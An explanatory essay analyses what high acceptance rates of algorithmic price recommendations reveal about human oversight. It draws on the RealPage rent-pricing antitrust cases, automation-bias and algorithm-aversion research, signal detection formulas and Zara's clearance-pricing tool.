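# What high acceptance rates of algorithmic recommendations do and do not show

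## What an acceptance rate is and the two ways it is read

Airlines, hotels, grocery stores and apartment landlords use software to work out what to charge. Often the software only proposes a price, and an employee decides whether to use it. The proposal is a recommendation, the employee is the reviewer, and the acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers follow. Companies can calculate this rate easily, so it tends to come up in arguments about who is really setting a price.

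Suppose a property manager receives ten suggested rents each morning, one for each type of apartment in the complex, and accepts nine and changes one. If most mornings go like this, the acceptance rate is about 90 percent. One observer concludes from this rate that the manager is clicking through a list and that the software sets the rents. Another concludes from the same rate that the software prices apartments well, that the manager has learned this, and that changing more of the rents would lose the landlord money.

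### How the choice reaches the manager

The most detailed public description of this routine is in the US government's antitrust complaint against RealPage, printed in the Federal Register (2025). RealPage is a Texas company whose programs YieldStar and AI Revenue Management price apartments across the United States. Every night the program calculates a rent for each floor plan, which is a group of similar units such as the one-bedroom apartments in a building. The next morning the property manager can accept that rent, keep yesterday's, or override the recommendation with another figure. RealPage's screen lists keeping yesterday's rent as a separate option, but when the program has proposed a change, this is also an override in the ordinary sense, because the manager has set a price other than the recommended one.

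Accepting recommendations takes much less work than refusing them. The manager can accept the whole list at once but has to refuse recommendations one at a time, with "specific business commentary" for each refusal. RealPage wants the reason to be something its model cannot account for, such as renovations in the building. A RealPage pricing advisor reads the reasons and takes any disagreement to the manager's superior. Landlords can also turn on an auto-accept function, which by default approves changes of up to 3 percent in a day and 8 percent in a week. All of this is the government's account, which was not tested at trial because the Justice Department and RealPage reached a proposed settlement.

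An acceptance rate also depends on what counts as accepting. RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted when the final floor plan rent is within 1 percent of it. If the program recommends raising a $2,000 rent to $2,100, any rent from $2,079 to $2,121 counts as acceptance, while $2,060 counts as a refusal even though the manager made more than half the recommended increase. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI tools for house hunters, is stricter and counts a recommendation as accepted only if the user acts on it without modifying it. The actual rates at RealPage's customers are disputed. RealPage's *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022) called 80 to 95 percent "common and expected", while RealPage (2024) put customers' rates far below what its critics had alleged.

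### The case that the software sets the price

One argument for reading a high rate as a sign that nobody is checking is that rejecting a recommendation takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work. A manager using RealPage who disagrees with a recommended rent has to justify it in writing and perhaps discuss it with the boss. It is rational for a manager with a list to clear before the day starts to accept a rent that looks a little off. According to the Federal Register text, one client complained to RealPage that the design made it hard to do anything except accept.

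The complaint also quotes internal training material in which RealPage hoped to build enough trust that clients would let auto-accept run with very wide limits and eventually accept everything. A landlord who agrees to that keeps the legal right to refuse any price, but nobody exercises that right for prices within the limits.

According to ProPublica's investigation of RealPage, company executive Andrew Bowen said at a conference that very few property managers would raise rents by double digits in a single month if they were doing it by hand. If managers approve rents they would not have chosen themselves, their approval is probably not what sets the price.

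I would not want to rest the whole conclusion on this, a skeptic might say, and the skeptic would have a point.

A bad rent could get through because accepting was easy, but that doesn't show whether many of the rents were bad. Ryan Kimura, a former RealPage executive, told ProPublica that property staff typically pushed back on 10 to 20 percent of recommendations. By contrast, he said, clients who accepted 100 percent "basically have a blindfold on and are pushing a button."

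### The case that the software has earned it

Decades of research on forecasting support the opposite reading. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behavior, which found that algorithms beat human forecasters by 10 percent on average and that humans did better much less often. Setting rents looks like a similar task because it repeats daily and generates a lot of data, and a manager working by hand has little information beyond the asking rents that competitors disclose.

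Camden Property Trust, an early user of YieldStar, had what one consultant called its "eureka moment" at some townhouses in Houston. Construction had closed the street behind them, and leasing staff wanted to offer a discount. YieldStar recommended higher rents, and the units rented for significantly more than the staff had expected.

On this view, the reviewer still has to supply what the model lacks. RealPage's examples include road construction, units that are not ready, and a new complex opening across the street. After Hurricane Harvey hit Houston in 2017, many landlords chose to cap rents while displaced households were looking for somewhere to live. If circumstances like these affect one recommendation in ten, a careful manager will accept the other nine.

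RealPage sells the software, and the forecasting studies were not about rents. "Good" here also means good for the landlord. Camden's tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006, after it introduced YieldStar, while its revenue grew by 7.4 percent. The company counted that as a success, though the tenants who moved out may not have.

### Rubber-stamping and warranted trust

A manager rubber-stamps a recommendation when they would have accepted it even if it were wrong. Speed is a poor guide to this because, as Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a one-word approval can follow real deliberation. A manager who would catch a data error that turned a sensible $2,100 into $2,900 is not rubber-stamping, however quickly they approve other recommendations.

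On a morning when all ten rents are sensible, the attentive manager and the inattentive one leave identical logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly observes that when people sign off on the work of AI research systems, a record of their accept and reject decisions contains no evidence that they could tell good work from bad. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on how companies measure their use of AI, notes that rubber-stamping would even get the best score on the paper's own instrument, since it produces high completion, few escalations and no overrides.

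Lumbroso's remedy is to record with each consequential decision what would have changed it, so that an outsider can test it. According to the complaint, RealPage's procedure collects reasons only for refusals, so at a 90 percent acceptance rate, 90 percent of decisions have no recorded reason.

Whether trust is warranted depends on why the reviewer accepts a recommendation. A manager's trust is warranted when there is good reason to expect the recommendation to be at least as good as the manager's own alternative. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives a stricter, causal definition, under which trust in a model is warranted if the model's actual ability to do its job causes that trust. The paper proposes testing this by making the model worse or better and measuring whether people's trust changes with it. Someone who trusts a program because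 it has a polished interface would still trust the worsened version, so that trust is unwarranted even if the program is excellent. Observing that a person trusts a program doesn't show whether the trust is warranted.

A manager can rubber-stamp recommendations and still have warranted trust in the software. Rubber-stamping concerns how the manager treats a particular recommendation, whereas trust can rest on how the software has performed over a year. If a manager compares revenue with similar buildings every quarter and would drop the software if revenue fell behind, that trust is warranted on either definition. The same manager may still approve the list unread every morning, including the $2,900 rent.

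### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists have produced this combination in the laboratory. Working with NASA in the 1990s, Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine and neglect other available evidence. In *Automation*, Skitka separates two kinds of resulting mistake. People commit an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and a commission error when they follow the machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

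In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events that required a response. Half of the students had an automated aid, which gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But they missed 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. These averages imply that they followed between 92 and 93 percent of all the instructions they got, including about two thirds of the wrong ones. Using the aid was a good decision, but they had become bad at catching its failures. They also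 underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent.

These participants were students, and the screen showed them evidence against each wrong instruction, whereas a property manager has nothing that shows the correct rent. Experts also follow wrong advice, though the effect can be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumor cells made up more or less than 25 percent of a sample. Across 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched from their first judgment to the AI's in 67. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, but a log of accepted advice would record all 67 the same way.

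People also err in the other direction. Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" for rejecting an algorithm that does better than the human alternative. In their five studies, participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and then chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in every study, but participants who had seen its results, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and the human perform, 610 saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to bet on it.

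So an override doesn't prove good judgment, since the manager may have lost faith in software that forecasts better than they do. The finding also gives some support to the view that software earns a high acceptance rate by being good. If people abandon software this readily after seeing it err, managers who have followed it for years may well have found it good. But this inference holds only if managers can see the errors and are free to act on them. A rent set too low, for example, is hard to recognize as an error because the apartment fills within days, which looks like a success.

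### What nobody gets to observe

One way to interpret a high acceptance rate is to check how the decisions turned out. *Measuring What Matters* recommends something like this for house hunting, where a high acceptance rate followed by disappointing tours would point to overreliance. Rent decisions are harder to judge by their outcomes. Nicole Lott, who managed a building near Dallas, told ProPublica that YieldStar recommended steep increases there and that leasing "slowed down to a crawl." The staff objected, and the landlord raised rents more gradually. Looking back, Lott thought the staff had been right in some cases and might have been wrong in others.

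Lott could not easily have been more definite, because nobody offered the same apartments at the same time at the rents the staff had resisted. Judging an override means estimating the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened under the choice that nobody made. Similarly, the Camden townhouses rented for more than the staff expected, but no one knows how quickly they would have filled at a discount.

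Selection causes a different problem, because managers do not override at random. They override when the street is closed or an apartment has stood empty for weeks, and apartments like that would probably earn less at any price. A company that compared its overridden rents with its accepted ones could conclude that its managers were reducing earnings when they had taken on the hard cases. Selection also affects what the acceptance rate describes. If auto-accept handles the small changes and managers open only the large ones, a 90 percent acceptance rate across all recommendations could come mostly from prices that no one looked at.

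## What can be deduced from an acceptance rate alone

Suppose that someone did know which recommendations were right. Call a rent right if it is within 5 percent of the rent that would have earned the landlord the most, and wrong if it is further off. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and b the share of wrong ones that the reviewer accepts. Accepted right recommendations then make up pa of the total, and accepted errors make up (1 − p)b. Together they give the acceptance rate A:

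A = pa + (1 − p)b

The catch rate is 1 − b. A company can calculate A from its log, but none of the quantities on the other side of the equation, and very different combinations of those quantities produce the same A.

### Three managers who accept 90 percent

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each manage apartments, and each has accepted 900 of 1,000 recommended rents. Ana and Ben use the same software, which is right 90 percent of the time. Ana recognizes every bad rent. Ben can't tell good rents from bad ones, but his boss likes to see some overrides, so he changes one rent in ten at random. Carla's software is right only 60 percent of the time. She never rejects a good rent, but she notices only a quarter of the bad ones.

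| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, a, b | 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6, 1, 0.75 |
| Right rents accepted | 900 | 810 | 600 |
| Wrong rents accepted | 0 | 90 | 300 |
| Right rents overridden | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong rents overridden | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Ben is rubber-stamping even though he overrides 100 rents, because he is just as likely to accept a wrong rent as a right one. When a and b are equal, p drops out of the formula and the acceptance rate equals a. With software that was right only 60 percent of the time, Ben would still accept 90 percent of the rents, while Ana's rate would fall to 60 percent.

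An audit of the overrides would not distinguish Ana from Carla, because both changed only rents that were wrong. They differ in the 900 rents they accepted, which an auditor has less reason to check.

Carla also did more good than one might guess from her 300 accepted errors. If changing a wrong rent always produces a right one, she ends up with 700 right rents, compared with 600 if her landlord had applied the software's rents unread. Ana also adds 100, going from 900 to 1,000. Ben finishes with 820, which is fewer than his landlord would have had by applying the software's rents unread.

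### What the rate does prove

Someone who accepts 90 percent of recommendations changes the other 10 percent, so their review can have corrected or spoiled at most 10 percent of all cases. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to decisions with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan. If an AI system is right 70 percent of the time and people follow 70 percent of its recommendations, between 40 and 100 percent of the final decisions will be right, depending on which recommendations they reject. By the same calculation, if they follow 95 percent, between 65 and 75 percent of the final decisions will be right.

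An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), gives a range that is too wide. For a system that is right 66.7 percent of the time and that people follow 90 percent of the time, it puts the final accuracy between 43.3 and 77.7 percent. Changing a tenth of the decisions can move accuracy by at most ten points, so the range should be 56.7 to 76.7 percent.

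A very high acceptance rate therefore shows that the reviewers had little effect on the prices, good or bad. To conclude that they accepted errors, one also has to know something about p. The share of all cases that are accepted errors is (1 − p)b, which by the formula equals A − pa. Since a can't be larger than 1, this share is at least A − p.

If a reviewer accepts 95 percent of the recommendations from software that is right 80 percent of the time, the reviewer catches at most 25 percent of the software's errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 200 are wrong, but the reviewer overrides only 50 and so accepts at least 150 wrong ones. The catch rate reaches 25 percent only if all 50 overrides are justified.

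The bound also applies to claims made in defense of the reviewers. If a company with a 95 percent acceptance rate claims that its managers catch every error, then b is zero and A equals pa. Since a cannot exceed 1, p must be at least 95 percent. The company's claim therefore implies that its software is wrong no more than one time in twenty.

When the acceptance rate A is below the software's accuracy p, we can't deduce that the manager accepted any wrong recommendations. Suppose the software is right 95 percent of the time and the manager accepts 90 percent of its recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and the manager overrides 100. Those 100 could include all 50 wrong recommendations or none of them, in which case the manager accepted all 50.

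People can accept most of a system's bad advice even when their acceptance rate is below p. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices in 16 online used-car listings were reasonable or too high. An AI system advised them on each car, and the researchers chose the listings so that its advice was right 75 percent of the time, going by the verdicts of three automotive experts. Participants accepted 69.5 percent of the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest treating an acceptance rate below the system's accuracy as under-reliance, and these participants did reject a lot of good advice. But they also accepted about 61 percent of the bad advice. Their final judgments were right 64 percent of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with the system.

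If the acceptance rate is exactly 100 percent, we can deduce the catch rate without knowing p, because the clients accepted every recommendation, including any wrong ones. Ryan Kimura's remark about blindfolded clients fits this case. The clients didn't necessarily lose money, though, since the software might have been very good.

### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to accept

Mid-twentieth-century radar researchers had a similar problem with their operators. An operator who reports every flicker on the screen will catch every aircraft, even if they can't tell an aircraft from a flock of birds. Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of this work, separates a person's sensitivity (how well they tell signals from noise) from their criterion (how much evidence they require before they respond). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024)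 applies the theory to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

A property manager finds some recommended rents more plausible than others and accepts all those above a certain level of plausibility. Right rents tend to look more plausible than wrong ones, but some wrong rents look more plausible than some right ones. A manager who lowers the level will accept more of both. To accept more right rents and fewer wrong ones, the manager has to get better at telling them apart, perhaps by learning more about the building.

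Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculate both quantities for people who receive advice from AI. In the notation used here, the standard formulas are:

d′ = z(a) − z(b)

c = −½ [z(a) + z(b)]

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes about 1.28. A d′ of zero means the person can't distinguish right from wrong advice. A negative c means they lean toward accepting.

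Suppose the software recommends the right rent 80 percent of the time. A manager who accepts 95 percent of the right rents and 70 percent of the wrong ones has a d′ of 1.12 and a c of −1.08. A manager who accepts 90 percent of each has a d′ of zero and a c of −1.28. Both managers accept 90 percent of the recommendations overall.

An acceptance rate alone cannot determine both d′ and c, even if p is known. If the software is right 90 percent of the time and the acceptance rate is also 90 percent, the manager might be Ana, who catches every error, or someone who accepted all 100 wrong rents and overrode 100 right ones. Every catch rate between those extremes is also possible. Calculating d′ and c requires separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations.

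Mishra and colleagues could calculate these separate rates because they had the experts' verdicts. One group of participants saw only the AI system's overall opinion of each car. A second group also saw the system's opinions based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, with a written explanation for each opinion. The acceptance rate was 64.9 percent in the first group and 74.1 percent in the second.

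A company that observed only this increase might welcome it as growing trust or worry about complacency, and either reaction would be partly right. Final judgments were right more often with the full display than with the plain one (66.9 percent compared with 61.8), but participants caught less of the wrong advice (35.4 percent compared with 43.8). These figures put d′ at about 0.31 for the plain display and 0.38 for the full one, both poor, while c moved from −0.31 to −0.56. People had mostly become readier to agree, and this improved their accuracy because the advice was usually right. The fall in the catch rate is less certain than the other results, because the differences among the experiment's four groups in how they handled wrong advice were small enough to be due to chance.

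The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of how much people rely on software because it includes the cases where they would have made the same choice by themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) deals with this by defining reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment.

The share of final decisions that match an AI's advice can be much higher than the share of disagreements in which people adopt that advice. Berger and colleagues analyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People's own judgment differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time if the AI was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. If people never changed their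 minds when the AI agreed with them, as the researchers assume, final decisions matched the AI's advice about three quarters of the time. That overall rate makes people look fairly compliant, but they switched in fewer than three in ten disagreements and usually kept their own answer even when the AI was right.

A property manager doesn't normally write down a rent before opening the software's list. The log therefore doesn't show which recommendations the manager would have disagreed with, so we can't use it to calculate reliance in this narrower sense.

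### When checking pays

So far, more catching has looked better than less. But reviewers cost money, and a landlord might reasonably decide to leave some errors alone. If reviewers never spoil a right recommendation, reading one is worth the expense when

(1 − p) × chance of catching an error × gain from correcting it > cost of the review

Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of errors and each review takes €1 of staff time. If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong and each error costs €20, a review saves 0.05 × 0.6 × €20, or €0.60 on average, which is less than it costs. A reviewer who caught every error would only break even. Now suppose only one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, but each error costs €5,000. A review then saves 0.001 × 0.6 × €5,000, or €3 on average, which is three times what it costs.

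A company's acceptance rate doesn't show whether checking recommendations makes or loses money. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of errors and never reject a correct recommendation would accept 97 percent of recommendations in the case where checking loses money and 99.94 percent in the case where it makes money. To an outsider, 99.94 percent would look like the clearest case of nobody checking. The work would also be very dull, because a reviewer would read about 1,700 recommendations for each error caught.

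Reviewers probably could not keep catching 60 percent of errors under those conditions, and only tests with known errors can measure the rate. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the rate depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the reviewer's ability. A rent of $29,000 for a one-bedroom apartment is easy to spot, but a rent that is 8 percent too low because the model has missed a new train station may look normal.

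Real reviewers also override right recommendations, and the resulting harm must be subtracted from the benefit of review. This harm equals p(1 − a) multiplied by the average harm of a mistaken override. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode wrong advice in 9.7 percent of all judgments and right advice in 20.8 percent. At those rates, the average benefit of correcting an error would have to be more than twice the average harm of a mistaken override for review to do more good than harm, even without counting the reviewer's time.

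A company can also pay for better review. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. Across the ten datasets, this led to correct decisions 4.45 percentage points more often than showing people the AI's advice did. The second person was needed in about a third of cases, so each additional correct decision took seven or eight extra human judgments. That much extra work may be justified for a cancer diagnosis, but not for setting the price of yogurt.

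The gains in these sums are the landlord's, so what a high rent costs the tenant is left out.

### Why prices are rarely just right or wrong

A price can be wrong by a little or a lot, whereas a diagnosis of skin cancer is either right or wrong. Small pricing errors usually cost very little, because profit tends to be nearly flat around the best price. If a hotel charges slightly too much, it loses a few guests but earns more from each of the others, and the two effects almost cancel out.

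A hypothetical hotel with 200 rooms fills 100 of them on a quiet night at €100, and loses one guest for every euro it adds to the price. Ignoring cleaning costs, its best price is €100, which earns €10,000. It earns €9,975 at €105, €9,900 at €110 and €9,600 at €120. A price 5 percent too high therefore loses a quarter of one percent of the night's income, while a price 20 percent too high loses 4 percent, so an error four times as large loses sixteen times as much.

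The value of p therefore depends on how far off a price can be before someone calls it wrong. For example, the software's prices might follow a bell curve centred on the best price, €100, with a standard deviation of €10. If "right" means within €5 of the best price, the software is right 38 percent of the time. Within €10 it is right 68 percent of the time, and within €20 it is right 95 percent of the time. If the acceptance rate is 90 percent, the bound implies that at least 52 percent of all recommendations were accepted errors with the €5 tolerance, and at least 22 percent with the €10 tolerance. With the €20 tolerance, the bound gives no minimum above zero. A critic and a defender of the software could therefore calculate different minimums from the same acceptance rate, both correctly, by choosing different tolerances.

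It would be more useful to know how much money the accepted errors cost. Catching many small errors may not save enough to justify an employee's time, but catching one price with a misplaced decimal point may pay for weeks of checking.

Profit isn't always flat, though. Suppose the hotel has only 100 rooms. At €110 it still earns €9,900, but at €90 it turns ten guests away and earns only €9,000. Overpricing by €10 costs 1 percent of the night's income, while underpricing by the same amount costs 10 percent. As with rents, underpricing is also harder to notice, because the hotel is full.

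Overrides are harder to interpret for the same reason. In a task with two answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but a manager who rejects a price of €130 may replace it with €70, which is just as far from the best price. Overriding the wrong recommendation counts as a catch even though it didn't fix the error. An override can also make little difference to income. Under RealPage's rule that a price within 1 percent counts as accepted, moving a €100 room to €103 would count as a refusal, although in the 200-room hotel it would change the night's income by only €9.

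In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) examine language model recommendations whose correctness nobody can establish. They test how widely a recommendation is supported by checking whether the model keeps choosing the same option when they repeat the question, reword it or add reasonable detail. A hotel could ask a model to choose between €100 and €120 for a Tuesday in March, then ask again, adding that a trade fair will be in town. If the answer changes, the original recommendation had only conditional support, and a reviewer would know to check the local calendar. But the test measures only how steady the model's choices are, so a model that consistently preferred prices 20 percent too high could pass.

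## Acceptance rates reported for rent and retail pricing software

Most of what outsiders know about acceptance rates at real companies comes from court filings, company statements and former employees. The people who supply the figures often have a stake in how high they are. For RealPage's rent software, one published figure is 40 to 50 percent and another is as high as 90 percent, probably in part because the people quoting the figures meant different things by "acceptance."

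### The dispute over RealPage's rate

In 2022, former RealPage employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90 percent of the software's recommendations. That figure is a maximum, but acceptance rates of 80 to 90 percent seem to have been ordinary, not confined to the most compliant buildings. Ryan Kimura estimated that property staff pushed back on 10 to 20 percent of recommendations, and RealPage gave a similar acceptance range in its own FAQ that year.

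*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the class actions that renters filed in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The renters alleged that the software helped landlords collude to raise rents, so a high acceptance rate now counted against the company. In June 2024, RealPage responded that its customers accept recommendations at "widely varying rates" far below those alleged, but it gave no number. It added that customers can reject any recommendation and that it never punishes them for doing so.

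A company selling pricing software has a reason to quote a high acceptance rate to customers, and a company accused of coordinating rents has a reason to quote a low one. Either figure could be true, depending on how acceptance is defined.

The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026), which reprints the government's amended complaint of January 2025, has the most precise figures. Under RealPage's 1 percent definition, landlords across the country accepted an average of 40 to 50 percent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. When the government widened the definition, it found that nearly 60 percent of final rents were within 2.5 percent of the recommendation and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent.

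The first of these figures supports RealPage, since it is about half the rate that the former employees described. But both sides could be right, given the last figure. If the employees counted any rent within 5 percent of the recommendation as following the software, they would have put the rate above 85 percent, close to what they told ProPublica. This is only a guess about what they meant.

An average can also hide large differences between landlords. A national rate of 45 percent could come from landlords who all accept about half of their recommendations, or from some who accept 90 percent and others who accept almost none. If rates vary as widely as RealPage claims, the former employees' much higher figures may have been accurate for some buildings.

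### The bands on a $2,000 rent

Suppose the software recommends a rent of $2,000 for each of 100 apartments. If the final rents followed the government's figures, 40 to 50 of them would be within $20 (1 percent) of the recommendation, nearly 60 within $50 (2.5 percent), and more than 85 within $100 (5 percent).

Final rents therefore cluster near the recommendation. Of the 100 rents, 40 to 50 fall within $20 of it, a range $40 wide, and each further $40 of width adds only about ten. Managers who ignored the software would be unlikely to set rents within $20 of its recommendations so often, unless it mostly recommended rents close to those they already charged.

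That exception matters because managers start each day from yesterday's rent. The table shows three managers who all charged $2,000 yesterday.

| Recommended rent | Rent the manager sets | Gap from the recommendation | Share of recommended increase made | Accepted within 1%? | Within 2.5%? | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,200 | $2,150 | 2.3% | 75% | No | Yes | Yes |
| $2,060 | $2,000 | 2.9% | 0% | No | No | Yes |
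| $2,015 | $2,000 | 0.7% | 0% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first manager makes three quarters of a large recommended increase, but this counts as a refusal under RealPage's definition. The software can therefore have a lot of influence even when the acceptance rate is low, as the government argued. The third manager ignores the software and keeps yesterday's rent, which counts as an acceptance.

Widening the band fixes the first problem but makes the second worse. Under the 5 percent definition, a manager who kept the price at $2,000 would be counted as accepting every recommendation between $1,905 and $2,105. A manager who ignored every change within the default auto-accept limit of 3 percent a day would have a perfect acceptance rate.

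Interpreting the 85 percent figure requires knowing how often the previous day's rent was already within 5 percent of the new recommendation, a baseline the government does not give with its percentages. If that was the case 80 percent of the time, managers could have reached 80 percent by leaving rents unchanged, and the figure would be weak evidence of influence, whereas a baseline of 40 percent would make it strong evidence.

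According to the complaint, a RealPage employee considered the spread between the recommended and final rents a more useful measure of the model's adoption than a simple count of acceptances and refusals. Using the spread doesn't require anyone to choose a cutoff. If the software recommends $2,200, a manager who sets $2,150 has a spread of $50 and one who stays at $2,000 has a spread of $200, but RealPage's definition treats the two alike.

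But the spread alone can also mislead. In the table, the first manager's spread is $50 and the second's is $60, although the first mostly followed the software and the second ignored it. Dividing each spread by the recommended change shows that the first manager left out a quarter of the increase and the second left out all of it. This calculation still assumes that the manager would have kept charging $2,000 without the software. The software didn't influence a manager who was already planning to ask for $2,150.

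The government was trying to show that RealPage influenced rents, not to find out whether managers checked them. The manager who cut a recommended $2,200 to $2,150 might have spent an hour looking at vacancies first or not looked at all.

### Acceptances and refusals that nobody decided on

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent is within 1 percent of the recommended rent, whether or not a person approved it. The 40 to 50 percent acceptance rate therefore includes recommendations that auto-accept approved in full, and the published figures don't separate these from the ones managers accepted.

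A recommendation can also count as refused when no one reviewed and rejected it. RealPage offers a setting called partial auto-accept, which applies as much of a recommended change as the landlord's limit allows. If the limit is 3 percent and the software recommends raising a $2,000 rent by 8 percent, to $2,160, the setting raises the rent to $2,060. That is 4.6 percent below the recommendation, so it counts as a refusal.

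According to the complaint, RealPage trained its pricing advisors to persuade reluctant landlords to turn on auto-accept with limits of zero, so that it would approve no changes. After that, the advisors only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits. If a landlord resisted, RealPage's training called for an "accountability conversation." The acceptance rate could rise over the years simply because landlords had widened their limits.

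Because the software makes recommendations daily, the acceptance rate can also understate its effect on rents. If it recommends $2,100 every day from Monday to Friday and the manager keeps the rent at $2,000 until accepting on Friday, the acceptance rate for the week is 20 percent, but the apartment ends the week at $2,100. The government similarly complains that RealPage's measure leaves out the cumulative effect of acceptances over time. The measure also leaves out the adjustments the software makes to the prices of individual apartments after a manager accepts or rejects the rent for a floor plan. According to the government, the software used competitors' private data to make these adjustments. A manager who rejected every floor plan recommendation would still have been using the software's adjustments.

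Refusals don't necessarily show independent judgment, either. The government alleges that in September 2021 a property manager at Cortland, one of the landlords it sued, called two competitors for their rents on two- and three-bedroom apartments to decide how to respond to YieldStar. If the manager had then overridden the software, the override would have looked like independent judgment in the log, even though the new price was based on competitors' rents.

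### Where the cases stand

All of these acceptance figures remain allegations. RealPage denies any wrongdoing, and it settled with the Department of Justice on the terms of the *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) without a trial, testimony or any admission. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

The renters' class action in a federal court in Tennessee also ended without a verdict. Its settlements created a fund of $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official claims website. Strupp reports that the court approved the settlements in a filing of October 15, 2026.

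Some states are still pursuing claims against RealPage. North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's case remained active after the federal settlement, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a group of states asking the court to reject RealPage's argument that the settlement ends their claims. A trial in one of these cases could still test the figures.

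The federal settlement will also make later acceptance rates hard to compare with earlier ones. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage may not impede landlords who want to override a price, and each landlord must set its own limits for automatic acceptance. With narrow exceptions, the software must also stop using private data from competing properties to calculate rents. Acceptance rates could therefore fall because overriding a price has become easier or because the recommendations have changed, even if managers check them no more carefully than before.

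The government has also tried to restrict incentives to accept recommended rents. In July 2026 it proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, another of the landlords. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would prohibit Willow Bridge from using another company's software if that software requires it to accept recommended rents or rewards it financially for doing so.

### Zara's managers and the old inventory rule

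Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, worried that its managers were refusing too many pricing recommendations. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied a tool that recommends price cuts for Zara's end-of-season clearance sales, which usually last 10 to 12 weeks. In each country, one manager decides every week which prices to cut and by how much, with the help of a small committee. The tool forecasts demand and recommends the prices predicted to bring in the most revenue.

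In a 2008 pilot in two countries, Zara's pricing tool raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Zara paid its country managers in proportion to the revenue they generated, so it expected them to follow the tool's recommendations without any pressure. But in the winter 2010 sales, managers set exactly the recommended price only 61.0 percent of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 percent of the time in franchise countries.

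This is a stricter definition than RealPage's, since a difference of one cent would count as a deviation. On the other hand, agreement was easy, because the median recommended price cut across all countries was zero, so at least half of the recommendations were to leave the price alone. A manager who never changed a price would have matched the tool at least half the time on average, which is more often than the franchise managers did.

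Franchise managers set a price below the tool's recommendation in 38.5 percent of cases and above it in 15.1 percent. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace much of this to a rule of thumb that managers had used before the tool existed. They divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales to see how many weeks it would last, and they cut the price if the stock would outlast the clearance period.

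This rule can lose money. Suppose a country has 100 sweaters left with ten weeks to go, and eight a week are selling at €30. The stock would last twelve and a half weeks, so the old rule calls for a price cut. If the manager cuts the price to €20 and sells all 100, the sweaters bring in €2,000. At €30 only 80 would sell, but they would bring in €2,400. The twenty unsold sweaters would look like a failure on the manager's report, even though keeping the higher price earned more.

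The data fit this explanation. For each additional week that the stock would last, managers in both groups of countries were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommended price, and their departures were larger. Zara had modelled the tool's screen on its old weekly reports, so the figures for stock and speed of sales were still prominent.

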